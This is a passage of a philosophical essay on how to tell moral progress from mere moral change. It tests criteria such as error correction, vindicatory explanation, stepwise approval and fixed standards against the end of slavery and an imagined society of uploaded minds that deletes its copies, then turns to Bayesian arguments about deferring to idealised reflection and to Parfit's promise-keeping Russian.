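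In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown called abolition "very unlikely" given how the world looked in the 18th century. He thinks the least likely part was that a movement formed at all, since it had no real precedent. Once it existed, its success became much more likely. In another interview, *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown is more cautious. He denies that abolition was inevitable but says he is not calling it unlikely.

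Brown knows of no slaveholding society in the Americas that gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. He also says that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or pressure. That seems too strong, because the revolution in which Haiti's slaves freed themselves began in 1791, sixteen years before Britain banned even its own slave trade.

Some of Brown's critics think he and those who rely on him look at too few people. Schliesser (2022) objects in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* that MacAskill, who draws heavily on Brown, credits abolition to a small group of activists and neglects revolution, war and payments to slave owners. If resistance by slaves did much to end slavery, abolition depended less on whether a few Quakers took up the cause. Palmer (2009) asks in *How Ideology Works* whether the main writers Brown cites influenced anyone.

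It also seems a remarkable coincidence that the movement arose in the first country to industrialise. Brown accepts that historians haven't settled how the two are connected. But he rejects the idea that growing wealth would have ended slavery anyway, because the richest nations of 18th-century Europe were deeply committed to it.

The evidence that abolition could have come much later seems fairly good. The evidence that slavery might still be legal in 2026 is weaker, because every later chance at abolition would also have had to fail. In either case, luck in how a change came about doesn't count against the change.

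### Four marks and a city of copies

Philosophers have proposed several ways to recognise an improvement without relying on the approval of those who have changed:

1. The change removed errors of fact or logic.
2. The later view explains why the earlier one seemed right and where it went wrong.
3. The people who took each step approved of it.
4. The result satisfies our present standards, held fixed.

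We can test them on the end of slavery, which nearly everyone now regards as an improvement, and on an imaginary change that is harder to judge.

In a hypothetical city of uploaded minds, a citizen who needs help at first makes a copy of herself in the morning and merges its memories with her own in the evening. Merging is expensive, so later generations have each copy write a few notes before they delete it. Some copies change their minds during the day and ask to go on living. The citizens delete them anyway, because the copy consented that morning, before it separated from the original. Most people today would call this killing someone who is begging to live, but the citizens think of it as going to sleep.

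### Removing errors

The philosopher Charles Taylor defends the first mark in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989) with the example of Joe, who isn't sure whether he loves Anne because he resents her and assumes that nobody can love a person they resent. Once he sees that people can feel both, he is sure that he loves her. He trusts this new belief because he knows what confusion he has cleared up. He doesn't first decide that the belief is better and then infer that he has made progress.

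People can often recognise a factual or logical error without sharing the values of those who corrected it, which helps with the problem of self-approval. Defenders of slavery had long claimed that slaves were captives from just wars whose captors had spared their lives. Brown says that by the later 18th century critics had made this claim look like a convenient fiction. A slaveholder could admit that it was one without giving up any of his values.

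Taylor thinks people who defend atrocities usually depend on claims of this kind. He argues that even the Nazis did not openly reject the ban on murder. They said their victims were not really of the same species, or were a mortal danger.

But correcting errors explains only part of abolition. Brown thinks anyone who reflected on slavery could see that it was wrong, much as many people today eat meat even though they think it is cruel. If so, people's willingness to act changed most. The abolitionists also kept some serious errors, since almost all of them still believed in some form of racial inferiority.

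The citizens of the imaginary city would say that they too had corrected an error, the belief that a copy is a different person from its original. But two people could know everything about how copying works and still disagree about whether deleting a copy kills someone. We can't count the citizens' new view as a correction unless we already agree with them. They may even have introduced an inconsistency. If they let a patient withdraw consent before an operation, they need a reason not to let a copy do the same.

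### Explaining the earlier view

A change might also count as an improvement if it helps people understand their earlier mistakes. In *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative, and the Philosophy of Science*, Alasdair MacIntyre (2012, first published in 1977) considers a man who believes his colleagues value him and is suddenly fired. He needs a new account of his life that explains both how he could reasonably have thought they valued him and how that belief misled him.

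Taylor develops MacIntyre's idea with an example from physics. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves unless something keeps pushing it, so they couldn't explain why a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon. Galileo's successors explained that a moving body needs no push to keep going, and why the Aristotelians had looked in vain for whatever was pushing the cannonball. Nobody could give an equally good account of how people who understood inertia came to see that Aristotle had been right. Taylor takes this asymmetry as a sign that the change was a gain.

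Taylor thinks some moral changes have the same structure. In the 18th century, crowds watched executioners torture criminals to death. Taylor suggests that the crowds knew pain was bad, but thought that a terrible crime disturbed the order of the universe and that only a terrible punishment could restore it. Once people had good reason to stop believing in that order, there was much less to outweigh the ordinary reason for avoiding pain.

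A similar account fits Saffin, who thought God had arranged people in ranks. But Saffin could say of us that pride had made his descendants forget God. Bernard Williams (2000), in *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, calls an explanation of a change *vindicatory* if people on both sides have reason to recognise the change as an improvement. He doubts that the rise of liberal ideas has such an explanation. Liberals won, he says, but not necessarily by winning an argument, because they and their opponents didn't agree on what the argument was about. A scientific crisis begins when a theory fails to explain something, whereas the old political order fell because people lost confidence in its right to rule.

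This is probably too pessimistic about slavery. Sewall and Saffin argued from the same Bible, and defenders of slavery who appealed to just wars shared a standard with their critics. Taylor makes a similar point about women's rights. Opponents increasingly had to say that women were human beings with some claim to equality, but that they were less capable or that nature required them to have a different role. People could then test each of these excuses. Taylor admits that there is much less common ground to argue from when cultures are very far apart, and says we barely understand the place of human sacrifice in Aztec life.

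The citizens of the imaginary city do rather well by this mark. They can say that death used to destroy everything a person knew and planned, so people were right to dread it and were wrong only to extend that dread to the deaths of copies whose originals survive. We can reply that the citizens changed their minds because merging was expensive. Morris could say something similar about almost any change in values, since he thinks people adopt whatever values suit their way of life. The mark therefore favours neither us nor the citizens, because each side can explain the other's view.

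### Forty approved steps

Requiring people to approve of each step as they take it avoids having to trust the people at the end of the process, but it gives the wrong result for slavery. Abolition fails the requirement because slaveholders did not approve of it, and the United States fought a civil war over it. The city of copies passes, because every generation approved of the next small change.

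Approval of each step can fail as a test of moral improvement because people may approve of every step without approving of the total change. Suppose we represent moral views as numbers, and people accept any change of up to 5 units from the view they hold. After 40 steps, they can be 200 units from where they started. If the first group condemns any view more than 50 units from its own, its descendants can reach such a view on the eleventh step, even though no one accepted a change they found shocking.

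The distance depends on whether something keeps pushing people in one direction, and on who has to approve:

| Who must accept each new view | Direction of the steps | Distance after 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The generation that takes the step | Always the same | 200 |
| The generation that takes the step | Random | Typically about 32 |
| That generation and its parents | Always the same | 100 |
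| The first generation as well | Any | At most 5 |

After 40 steps of 5 units in random directions, the typical distance from the start is only $5\sqrt{40}\approx32$ because the steps partly cancel out, and the first group would probably still tolerate the result. The danger is greater when a steady pressure, such as the resources needed to merge copies, pushes views in one direction. Giving the previous generation a veto halves the speed of this movement but doesn't stop it. Giving the first generation a permanent veto does stop it, but the same rule would have let the slaveholders of 1700 block abolition forever.

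The suggestion that a person should idealise in small steps has the same problem. Small steps make mistakes easier to notice, but only if the person still has the values needed to see them as mistakes.

### The novel and the pleasure machine

Approval is also worth less if someone has manipulated people into giving it. Carlsmith's example of a novel that turns altruists into egoists may be such a case. An altruist can predict that she would be glad to have read it, but that doesn't settle whether she should.

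In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith also describes a machine that produces intense bliss. People who spend time in it come to see the bliss as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. These are the same kind of signals that accompany travel, good food or falling in love. Someone who now cares about other things as well might see the users as addicts, while they would say that she doesn't know what she is missing.

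How the novel changes people can help us tell improvement from mere change. It might show the altruist that she has mostly been trying to impress others, which looks like persuasion. Carlsmith's Betty is devoted to a cause, but would reject her feelings about it if she knew they came from a wish to impress a friend. A reader can check such a suggestion, for instance by remembering whether she was generous when nobody was watching. Or the novel might simply make every generous character a fool and every selfish one charming, which looks like manipulation. The reader would lose her respect for generosity without learning anything about it, and an equally skilful novel with the roles reversed might have had the opposite effect.

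Strong feelings don't by themselves make persuasion illegitimate. Abolitionists circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into the hold, and the campaigner Thomas Clarkson recalled that it horrified everyone who saw it. The diagram worked quickly and without much argument, but it showed how slave ships really carried people, whereas an equally moving picture of contented passengers would have been a lie. Brown says the campaign forced people to see what they already knew and preferred not to think about.

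The pleasure machine is harder to classify because using it involves no deception. John Stuart Mill thought that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who have experienced both. The machine's users have experienced both its pleasures and ordinary ones, and they prefer the machine, so Mill's test seems to support them. But the machine may have altered their judgement as well as informed it. We could ask former users again after any craving had faded. If they regretted using the machine, as many former smokers regret smoking, we would have some reason to think it had distorted their judgement. If they still ranked it above everything else, their opinion would be harder to dismiss.

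A moral realist can say that the machine is an unreliable guide because it would make people value bliss no matter how good or bad bliss really was. An idealising subjectivist can't say this, but might instead ask what people cared about before entering the machine.

### Holding present standards fixed

Judging every later view by present standards would avoid the problem of the forty steps, because we would always measure change from the same starting point. Lewis considered a version of this idea. His theory seems to imply that seasickness and petty sleaze would have been good if we had been disposed to value them. He and the philosopher David Wiggins both discussed a remedy that ties values to the dispositions people *actually* have. Changing everyone's dispositions would then change what people valued but not what was valuable. Lewis doubted that this removed the worry, because people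 who loved petty sleaze could use the same words about their own actual dispositions.

Yudkowsky defends a similar view in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), with a comparison to arithmetic. The answer to "What is 2 + 3?" is still 5 if an engineer rewires a calculator to display 6. Yudkowsky thinks the word "right" likewise refers to a fixed question, whose answer doesn't change when somebody alters the people asking it, so a pill that made everyone enjoy murder would not make murder right.

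By this criterion, deleting unwilling copies counts as a loss however many generations approved of it, at least if our standards treat a copy as a person. Abolition counts as an improvement, but that hardly tests the criterion, since our standards come from a society that had already abolished slavery. If Saffin had held his own standards fixed in 1701, he could have counted abolition as a loss in the same way.

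A defender can reply that we should hold people's standards constant rather than their verdicts. Yudkowsky thinks the question we are asking is too complicated for us to know all its answers, and that it includes the kinds of argument that would change our minds. Saffin's standards included the Bible, and Sewall quoted a verse from Exodus that prescribes death for anyone who steals a man and sells him. Saffin disputed how the Bible applied to slavery, but he might have been wrong by his own standards.

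This reply helps, but its success depends on how much revision the standards allow. If they allow only corrections of fact and logic, some of Saffin's mistakes may be permanent. If they allow a person to abandon any value after enough argument, forty approved steps might count as a legitimate revision. Carlsmith points out that people can also question their procedures for reflecting. Someone who learns that a favoured procedure would make her give up a cherished value may decide to distrust the procedure. The same distrust would protect an altruist from the novel and Saffin from arguments for equality.

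Bernard Williams thinks people can see only so far past their own outlook. We might understand how people could come to live without some version of our most basic values, such as the belief that everyone deserves equal consideration, but we could only regard that future as a loss. He doesn't think this should shake our commitment to those values, because the same history formed both us and those values. He may be right about how people should live now, but his view implies that if our descendants rejected equal consideration for a good reason, we couldn't recognise the change as an improvement.

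### Progress without an endpoint

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell try to identify moral progress without specifying its endpoint. They list several kinds of improvement, including following sound rules more reliably, giving moral standing to those previously excluded, ceasing to condemn harmless acts and starting to condemn harmful ones. They treat such judgements as provisional, so later generations can correct them. They also distinguish moral progress in the full sense, which involves people using their moral capacities, from changes that merely happen to have good results. If slavery had ended only because machines were cheaper, the world would have been better, but people need not have become better at moral thinking.

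Their main example of progress is the widening of moral concern. They argue that human moral psychology responds to conditions. Where strangers are likely to bring disease, violence or competition for food, people tend to reserve their concern for their own group. Where life is safe and institutions work well, people can extend it to foreigners and even to animals. The process can also reverse, either because life becomes dangerous or because propagandists persuade people that outsiders are a threat.

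Buchanan and Powell's account resembles Hanson's claim about wealth, but Brown's examples of rich slaveholding nations count less against their account, since they can say that safety makes wider concern possible without guaranteeing it. Their account also agrees with Taylor's view that we can call one view better than another without knowing which is best.

Abolition fits Buchanan and Powell's account fairly well. It extended basic protections to millions of people, and moral argument played some part in it, even if many campaigners also wanted to look virtuous. The city of copies seems to have moved the other way, since it denies protection to beings who can think, suffer and ask to live. But the citizens would deny that they had excluded anyone, because they don't think a copy is a separate person. Applying the account means looking at whose interests a society has stopped counting, which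 is what the two sides disagree about.

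## What a predicted conclusion gives us reason to believe now

If we learned that our descendants would delete copies of themselves that were begging to live, few of us would decide that deleting them was fine, because our descendants' values might have changed for no good reason. But if we learned that we ourselves would approve after thinking for a thousand years, knowing all the facts and making no errors of reasoning, we would seem to have a reason to change our minds now, before hearing any argument.

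### The argument for deference

*Moral deference* means adopting a moral view because a better-placed judge holds it, without seeing the reasons oneself. The argument for deferring to idealised reflection is short:

1. Idealised reflection is more reliable about moral questions than a person's present judgement.
2. It would conclude that some claim, $p$, is true.
3. So the person should now be more confident of $p$.

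Deferring to the predicted conclusion of reflection is like deferring to a weather forecaster. Elga (2006) writes in *Reflection and Disagreement* that if a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60%, someone who defers to her completely should do the same, unless they know a relevant fact that she doesn't. If they have been secretly seeding the clouds, for instance, they should ask what she would think if she knew that too. This complication doesn't arise with idealised reflection, which by definition has all the information.

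The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that people should treat their own future selves in the same way. His *reflection principle* is

$$P(A \mid \text{I will later give } A \text{ probability } r)=r.$$

Someone who is certain that tomorrow they will think rain 25% likely should think it 25% likely today. If they don't know what they will think, they should take the average of the probabilities they might come to assign, weighted by how likely they are to assign each. So someone who follows the principle can't expect further thought to make them more confident of $p$ on average, because they would already have raised their confidence to match.

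The principle fails when people have reason to distrust their future judgement. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of the critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his reason when he heard the Sirens' song. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) describes a person who is about to take a drug that will make them 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. This future confidence gives them no reason to believe it now. Another person is eating spaghetti but expects to forget the meal and later think there is only a 10% chance that it was spaghetti. Someone who reflected alone for a thousand years might similarly forget what it was like to love a child.

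Briggs also gives an example that is closer to moral change. An agnostic is thinking of enrolling at a university where all the professors think people may choose what to believe, and she expects to become 90% confident that God exists. Whether this gives her a reason to believe in God now depends on what the university would do to her. It might teach her to notice evidence she has been missing, or it might ruin her standards. Briggs corrects the reflection principle to allow for this:

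$$P(A \mid \text{I will later give } A \text{ probability } r)=r-D_r.$$

Here $D_r$ is the average amount by which she expects her later confidence to exceed what her evidence will support.

Suppose a mother expects that long reflection would leave her 90% confident that favouring her own children is wrong. She thinks there is a 50% chance that reflection would do this by showing her good reasons for that much confidence, and a 50% chance that it would only wear down her attachment to her children, in which case her evidence would support only 20% confidence. Her expected overconfidence after reflection is then $D_r = 0.5\times 0 + 0.5\times(0.9-0.2) = 0.35$. Subtracting this from 0.9 gives 0.55, so she should now be 55% confident that favouring her children is wrong.

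A scientist in a small town thinks she has made a great discovery, but she knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt theirs within three months, and with good reason. Briggs thinks she should doubt it now instead of waiting for the contrary evidence, as long as she expects that evidence not to be misleading. If so, people can't reasonably stay fully confident in a moral conviction while accepting that good reasons they haven't yet heard would make them drop it.

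### Where a prediction comes from

We can't observe the results of idealised reflection, so we have to predict them from the evidence we have today. This limits how much a prediction can add to that evidence. Suppose a man predicts that reflection would lead people to condemn animal farming because he finds the arguments against it convincing. He has already used those arguments to form his own view, so he shouldn't count the prediction as further evidence for it. He would learn more from discovering that most people who study the question for years come to condemn animal farming, since they may have considered arguments he hasn't.

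Other predictions are easy only because the person has decided the result in advance. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* distinguishes open-minded reflection, in which people learn as much as they can before committing themselves, from conservative reflection, in which they protect some convictions from change from the start. A father who would protect his belief that parents may favour their own children can safely predict that it will survive reflection. But it would survive whether or not it was true, so its survival is no evidence that it is true.

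### Realists and subjectivists

For a moral realist, idealised reflection is a way of discovering moral truths, and it may lead to false conclusions even when people do it correctly. Huemer should expect a thousand years of reflection to be fairly reliable, because he thinks people can recognise moral truths. A realist who doubts that people can do this should expect to learn little from such reflection.

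Idealising subjectivists believe that the right kind of reflection can't lead to a false conclusion about what is valuable for a person. If they knew for certain which conclusion it would lead to, they would have no reason to doubt that conclusion. But they can still doubt whether a prediction is about the right kind of reflection.

Suppose a subjectivist is 60% confident that a certain procedure is the right one for him, and then hears that it would lead him to value torture for amusement. He had thought there was only one chance in a thousand that his properly idealised self would value such a thing, and he thinks a wrong procedure would produce this result one time in twenty. The chance that this procedure is the right one falls to

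$$\frac{0.6\times0.001}{0.6\times0.001+0.4\times0.05}\approx 3\%.$$

So he can keep his conviction and give up the procedure, but only if he is very confident about his own psychology. A realist would have to be confident about morality instead.

A subjectivist may also have no single conclusion to predict. The Rabbit Hole essay calls a person's values *under-defined* if slightly different versions of ideal reflection would leave that person with very different convictions. Learning that one version leads to $p$ would then give the person no more reason to accept $p$ than to accept the conclusions that the other versions lead to.

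### Nine times in ten

Suppose a realist trusts a procedure that endorses a claim nine times in ten if the claim is true and one time in fifty if it is false. Let $E$ mean that the procedure endorses $p$. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(p\mid E)=\frac{0.9\,P(p)}{0.9\,P(p)+0.02\,(1-P(p))}.$$

Endorsement multiplies the odds of any claim by $0.9/0.02=45$, but the result depends heavily on how likely the claim seemed before:

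| Chance before the endorsement | Chance after it |
|---|---|
| 30% | 95% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 4% |

A woman might think there is a 30% chance that farming animals for food is an atrocity, and a 0.1% chance that torture for amusement is permissible. If the procedure leads to the conclusion that farming animals for food is an atrocity, she should become nearly certain that it is. If it leads to the conclusion that torture for amusement is permissible, she should still be about 96% confident that such torture is wrong and that the procedure has produced one of its rare errors.

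This is a *Moorean* reply, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Sceptics argued that Moore could not know anything existed outside his mind, and he answered that he was more certain of having hands than of the sceptics' premises. Elga similarly argues that if the weather forecaster confidently predicted that it would rain eggplants, even someone who usually trusted her would conclude she had gone mad.

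Someone giving a Moorean reply doesn't have to say where the argument went wrong. In a review of Nathan Ballantyne's *Knowing Our Limits*, Fantl (2020) gives the example of a trick proof that 2 = 1. Someone who can't find the mistake can still be sure there is one.

Evidence can still overturn a conviction defended by a Moorean reply. A single endorsement makes a claim more likely true than false if its starting probability is above about 2.2%. If several procedures agreed and their mistakes were independent, two endorsements would raise a claim's probability from 0.1% to about 67%, and a third would raise it to about 99%. But procedures that all start from human minds probably share some flaws, so a billion simulated reflections might provide little more evidence than a few.

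On these figures, the woman should expect the procedure to endorse torture for amusement only about 2% of the time. Suppose she instead thinks there is a 20% chance that it would, but is still 99.9% sure that such torture is wrong. She must then think the procedure would endorse it about one time in five even if it is wrong. An endorsement would now multiply the odds that such torture is acceptable by only about 4.5, raising her credence in that claim from 0.1% to less than 0.5%. Someone who is sure that a conclusion is wrong, but seriously worried that reflection would lead to it, doesn't trust reflection much on that question and has little reason to defer to it.

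### Who may start at one in a thousand?

Saffin could have thought there was only one chance in a thousand that Adam had an equal right to liberty. If the procedure had then endorsed Adam's claim, Saffin could have replied that the procedure had probably failed, and his arithmetic would have been correct. So people who give the Moorean reply need a reason to think their starting probability is better than his.

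Fantl thinks that a person may keep a belief despite an objection they can't answer if their total evidence supports the belief strongly enough, and that we can only judge this case by case. Ballantyne doubts that people's evidence is often that strong on controversial questions. Saffin's evidence included the Bible as he read it and the opinions of many respectable men. But it also included Sewall's pamphlet, and Saffin had a financial reason not to be persuaded by it.

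A person can also check a starting probability against the record. Someone who repeatedly gives claims a one in a thousand chance of being true should find that about one in a thousand of them is. Suppose that 3% of the moral convictions that educated people held with complete confidence in 1700 have turned out to be mistaken. Nobody has counted, and we would have to rely on our own moral views to do so. But if the figure were right, and all we knew about a present conviction was that people held it just as firmly, we should give it a 3% chance of being wrong. A single endorsement of the opposite view would raise this to 58%.

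We usually know more. Saffin's belief in slavery did badly on Railton's test of how a conviction arose. The belief that torture for amusement is wrong should do better, because it mainly protects victims and requires little from anyone else. Its history is imperfect, since Roman crowds enjoyed watching people die in the arena. A starting chance of one in a thousand that such torture is permissible may therefore be too low, but one in thirty seems far too high.

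### Repugnance

People are usually confident that torture for amusement is wrong because the idea horrifies them, not because they have calculated how likely it is to be permissible. The bioethicist Leon Kass defended this kind of confidence in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning. He argued that nobody can fully explain what is so horrible about incest between a father and daughter, or about eating human flesh, yet people don't think this makes their horror any less justified. He concluded that revulsion at cloning might also express a wisdom that people can't fully put into arguments.

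Peter Singer drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), using an example from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. An adult brother and sister decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people call this wrong. They mention the dangers of inbreeding or emotional harm, which the story rules out, and then say they just know it is wrong. Singer thinks people react this way because inbreeding was dangerous for our ancestors. This gives us little reason to trust the reaction when the danger is absent.

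Past disgust at interracial marriage is a serious problem for Kass. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. In 1965, a Virginia judge wrote in the case of the married couple Richard and Mildred Loving that God had put the races on separate continents because he did not intend them to mix. Many people who agreed with the judge felt a revulsion they couldn't fully explain and saw no need to explain.

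Kass conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people have calmly come to accept some things that once repelled them. But revulsion could be evidence if people feel it more often at wrong acts than at harmless ones. If they felt it at 80% of gravely wrong practices and 40% of harmless but unfamiliar ones, revulsion would double the odds that an unfamiliar practice was wrong. That is some evidence, but much weaker than people usually take their revulsion to be. A practice from the distant future would probably be unfamiliar whatever its merits.

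Learning more about a practice can help us decide how far to trust our revulsion. Someone who got to know the Lovings would have found two people who loved each other, and no victim, while getting to know a survivor of torture would give them more reasons for horror. Kass could reply that familiarity also dulls people's reactions to real wrongs, as it presumably did for slaveholders used to seeing whippings. So it matters whether people are learning what a practice is like for those it affects, or just getting used to it.

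Repugnance at a conclusion should count against it only once. If the woman gave torture for amusement only one chance in a thousand of being permissible because it horrifies her, she can't cite her horror as a further reason to reject the procedure's verdict.

### Evolutionary debunking

Singer's argument about incest is an *evolutionary debunking argument*, which uses the evolutionary origin of a value to cast doubt on it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate such arguments with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

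Sharon Street applied this reasoning in 2006 to all our values at once:

1. Natural selection did a great deal to shape human values.
2. There is no reason to think that knowing independent moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce.
3. So if there are such truths, our values are very unlikely to match them.

For example, parents who loved their children left more descendants, and they would have done so whether or not parents have any special duty to their children.

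Other arguments of this kind concern only some values. According to Dale and Saad, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone, while other philosophers try to debunk retribution or the preference for our own species. If such arguments succeed, reflection could correct some of our values by relying on the rest. For instance, it might lead us to condemn animal farming, or even parents who favour their own children. A critic could reply that impartial concern is just concern for family extended to strangers, in which case evolution helped produce it too.

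If Street's argument is right, all our values are in doubt, including any we would use to make the corrections. Someone who reflected for a thousand years would still test some evolved values against others, and would use evolved values to choose the method. Dale and Saad point out that even the judgement that we ought to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, is open to the same doubt.

Street's argument would remove the woman's reason for being 99.9% sure that torture for amusement is wrong. But it would also remove her reason for thinking that the procedure endorses true claims more often than false ones. If the procedure endorsed both equally often, its verdict would leave the odds of any claim unchanged. So a moral realist can't use the argument to dismiss present convictions and then trust reflection to replace them.

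Some philosophers reject arguments like Street's because these arguments seem to discredit too many of our other beliefs. Dale and Saad note that when an argument targets much of what we believe, rejecting it may be more reasonable than overhauling all those beliefs. Moore replied to the sceptics in a similar way.

Street's own view, that value depends on what we already value, avoids the problem. By shaping our attitudes, evolution helped to determine what the moral truth is for us. Reflection then gives us reason to accept its conclusions, but only if we share its starting point. Creatures with a different evolutionary history, such as Darwin's bees, would have different moral truths, and their conclusions would tell us little about what we should value. The same could be true of post-human descendants with redesigned feelings.

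### Knowing only that something will fall

Often we can predict only that some of our moral convictions will turn out to be badly wrong, not which ones. This resembles the *preface paradox*, which the philosopher D. C. Makinson described in 1965. A historian carefully checks every claim in her book and believes each one. In the preface she writes that the book no doubt contains some mistakes. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable.

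The paradox is less puzzling if we think in degrees of confidence. Suppose the book makes 300 claims and the historian is 99% confident of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is $0.99^{300}\approx5\%$. If a reviewer then tells her there is at least one mistake, her confidence in each claim should fall only from 99% to about 98.95%.

The effect is larger for Evan Williams's fifteen practices. Suppose someone is 95% confident that each practice is not a moral catastrophe. If they learn that at least one of them is, their confidence about each should fall to about 91%. So the general prediction matters when we have a short list of fairly doubtful claims, but it barely affects our firmest convictions.

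Williams uses "moral catastrophe" to mean serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. He also argues from history that such a catastrophe is probably happening now. Nearly every society has sincerely approved of something terrible, and its members were as sure of their values as we are of ours. It would be surprising if ours were the first generation to get everything right, especially when society and technology are changing so fast.

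The objection that past societies look wicked only because we judge them by our own values gives us little reassurance. Either our values are mistaken, or nearly everyone before us was sincerely wrong, in which case sincerity and confidence guarantee very little.

Williams points out that we could be making mistakes in opposite directions. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year. If sentience is what matters, the slaughter of a hundred million pigs a year may be a catastrophe. If neither fetuses nor animals matter morally, then American culture may be wrongly pressing about a million women a year to raise children they didn't plan to have. Someone convinced that we are making a terrible mistake may therefore still not know which way to change their views.

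Past moral mistakes offer some guidance about which of our convictions to doubt. Many of the worst concerned people who couldn't make others listen to them, such as slaves. Animals can't either, so the prediction that we will give up some of our convictions should make us doubt our acceptance of animal farming more than the ban on murder.

### People who might have disagreed

Our descendants don't exist yet, and many people who would have disagreed with us will never exist. Philosophers also ask how we should respond to disagreement with people alive today. According to *conciliationism*, people should become less confident in a belief when they find that someone equally reliable disagrees. Elga defends a version that gives both opinions equal weight. He argues that otherwise, a person could conclude that they were more reliable than a friend just by noticing that the two often disagreed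 and assuming that the friend had made most of the mistakes.

Critics reply that conciliationism would leave people with no convictions on anything controversial. *More hope for conciliationism*, a recent defence, reports that one critic has written an "obituary" for the view and another has said there is "no hope" for it.

Thomas Kelly raised another difficulty in 2005. It may be an accident whether anyone actually disagrees with us. Barnett and Li, in *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement*, develop an example he suggested. A tyrant foresees which 1,000 people would come to believe a certain claim and executes them all. The 1,000 people left alive all deny the claim, but their agreement should hardly reassure them. Yet we can't worry about every possible dissenter either, because somebody could have disagreed with almost anything we believe.

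Barnett and Li explain the difference by asking how a dissenting opinion came to our attention. Suppose a million students take a maths test, and each has a 90% chance of getting any question right. You ask the teacher whether anyone disagrees with your answer to question 17, and she gives you a list of 100 students who do. This shouldn't worry you, since about 100,000 students would have got the question wrong even if you were right. But if you ask the student in the next seat and she has a different answer, you should be less confident. Her opinion counts because you didn't choose her for disagreeing with you. By the same reasoning, the opinions the tyrant's victims would have held also count.

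Colonial Massachusetts banned Catholic priests and hanged Quakers. Its religious agreement was weaker evidence because the colony had driven out or killed people who would have disagreed.

But Yudkowsky's child-eating aliens and Metzinger's AI are like the students on the teacher's list. Their inventors made them disagree with us, so the mere possibility of such minds gives us no reason to doubt our views. Forecasting what most of our descendants would believe, without regard to whether the answer would shock us, would be more like asking the student in the next seat. Even then, the forecast would matter only if we had reason to think those descendants were reliable judges.

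Ballantyne worries about arguments as well as opinions. In his 2014 paper, as summarised in PhilArchive's *Results for 'counterfactual philosophers'*, he argues that thinking about philosophers who could have been working among us can lead us to give up philosophical beliefs. As Fantl explains the worry, it may be only a historical accident that nobody has yet found a devastating objection to some of our controversial beliefs. Other possible philosophers might have answered the objection, but that doesn't remove the worry, because we would not know which of them was right.

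Ballantyne could argue that he doesn't need to select only the philosophers who disagree with us, as we might accuse him of doing. If history had produced a different set of able philosophers, even a fair sample of them would probably have raised some good objections we have never heard.

It would be bold to claim that most of those philosophers would have agreed with us. The philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2012) compares this kind of claim to a physicist saying that there could not be a fundamental physics without quarks, meaning that the evidence rules out every good theory without them. Hardly any moral view has such strong support. The view that gratuitous torture is wrong may come close, at least for creatures with human feelings, but views about how to weigh liberty against equality do not.

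### Is fallibility all it shows?

A credible prediction that reflection would lead us to accept an already plausible claim seems to be evidence about the claim itself. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that animal farming is an atrocity, and then learns that careful reflection would probably condemn it, has learned something about animal farming as well as about human error. Some people would say that the prospect of an abhorrent future morality shows only that we are fallible, which we knew already. This seems right when the prospect is just an imagined mind that approves of torture, or a general warning that some of our convictions will fall.

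Fallibilists can also differ enormously in how likely they think a mistake is. One might think there is a 30% chance that animal farming is an atrocity, while another thinks there is one chance in a million. After the procedure endorsed the claim, the first should be 95% confident of it, but the second should still give it less than one chance in 20,000. Saffin, as a Puritan, would readily have agreed that human judgement is fallible, and he could have said so while keeping Adam in slavery.

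## Should the prospect change what we do?

Someone who doubts a moral conviction still has to decide how to act on it. That decision is hardest for people who can limit what their successors can do, because they have to decide how much to trust their present values over values they don't yet hold.

### The Russian and his wife

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and wants the peasants to have the land, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he loses his ideals and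 asks her to revoke the document.

Normally, someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit compares this with a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. A smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes is different, because craving clouds his judgement when he begs for one. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. His wife can believe she is still bound only if she thinks that the man she made the promise to is gone, and that her present husband can't speak for him. Parfit finds this belief natural. He thinks what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories and character, which can weaken over a lifetime.

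Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the same reasoning frees the husband. If the older man counts as someone else, then the young man gave away someone else's inheritance, and Parfit holds that a promise can bind only the person who makes it. Beck adds that twenty years will have changed the wife too, and that she is a widow if her first husband has in effect died.

The word "corrupted" matters a lot here. It doesn't appear in the version of the story in Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), where the young man speaks only of a later self. Suppose a young landowner who believed in serfdom feared becoming a socialist and made his wife promise never to let him free the serfs. She could feel just as loyal to the young man she married, but most people today would want her to break the promise. So loyalty to an earlier self can't by itself make the wife's refusal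 right in Parfit's story.

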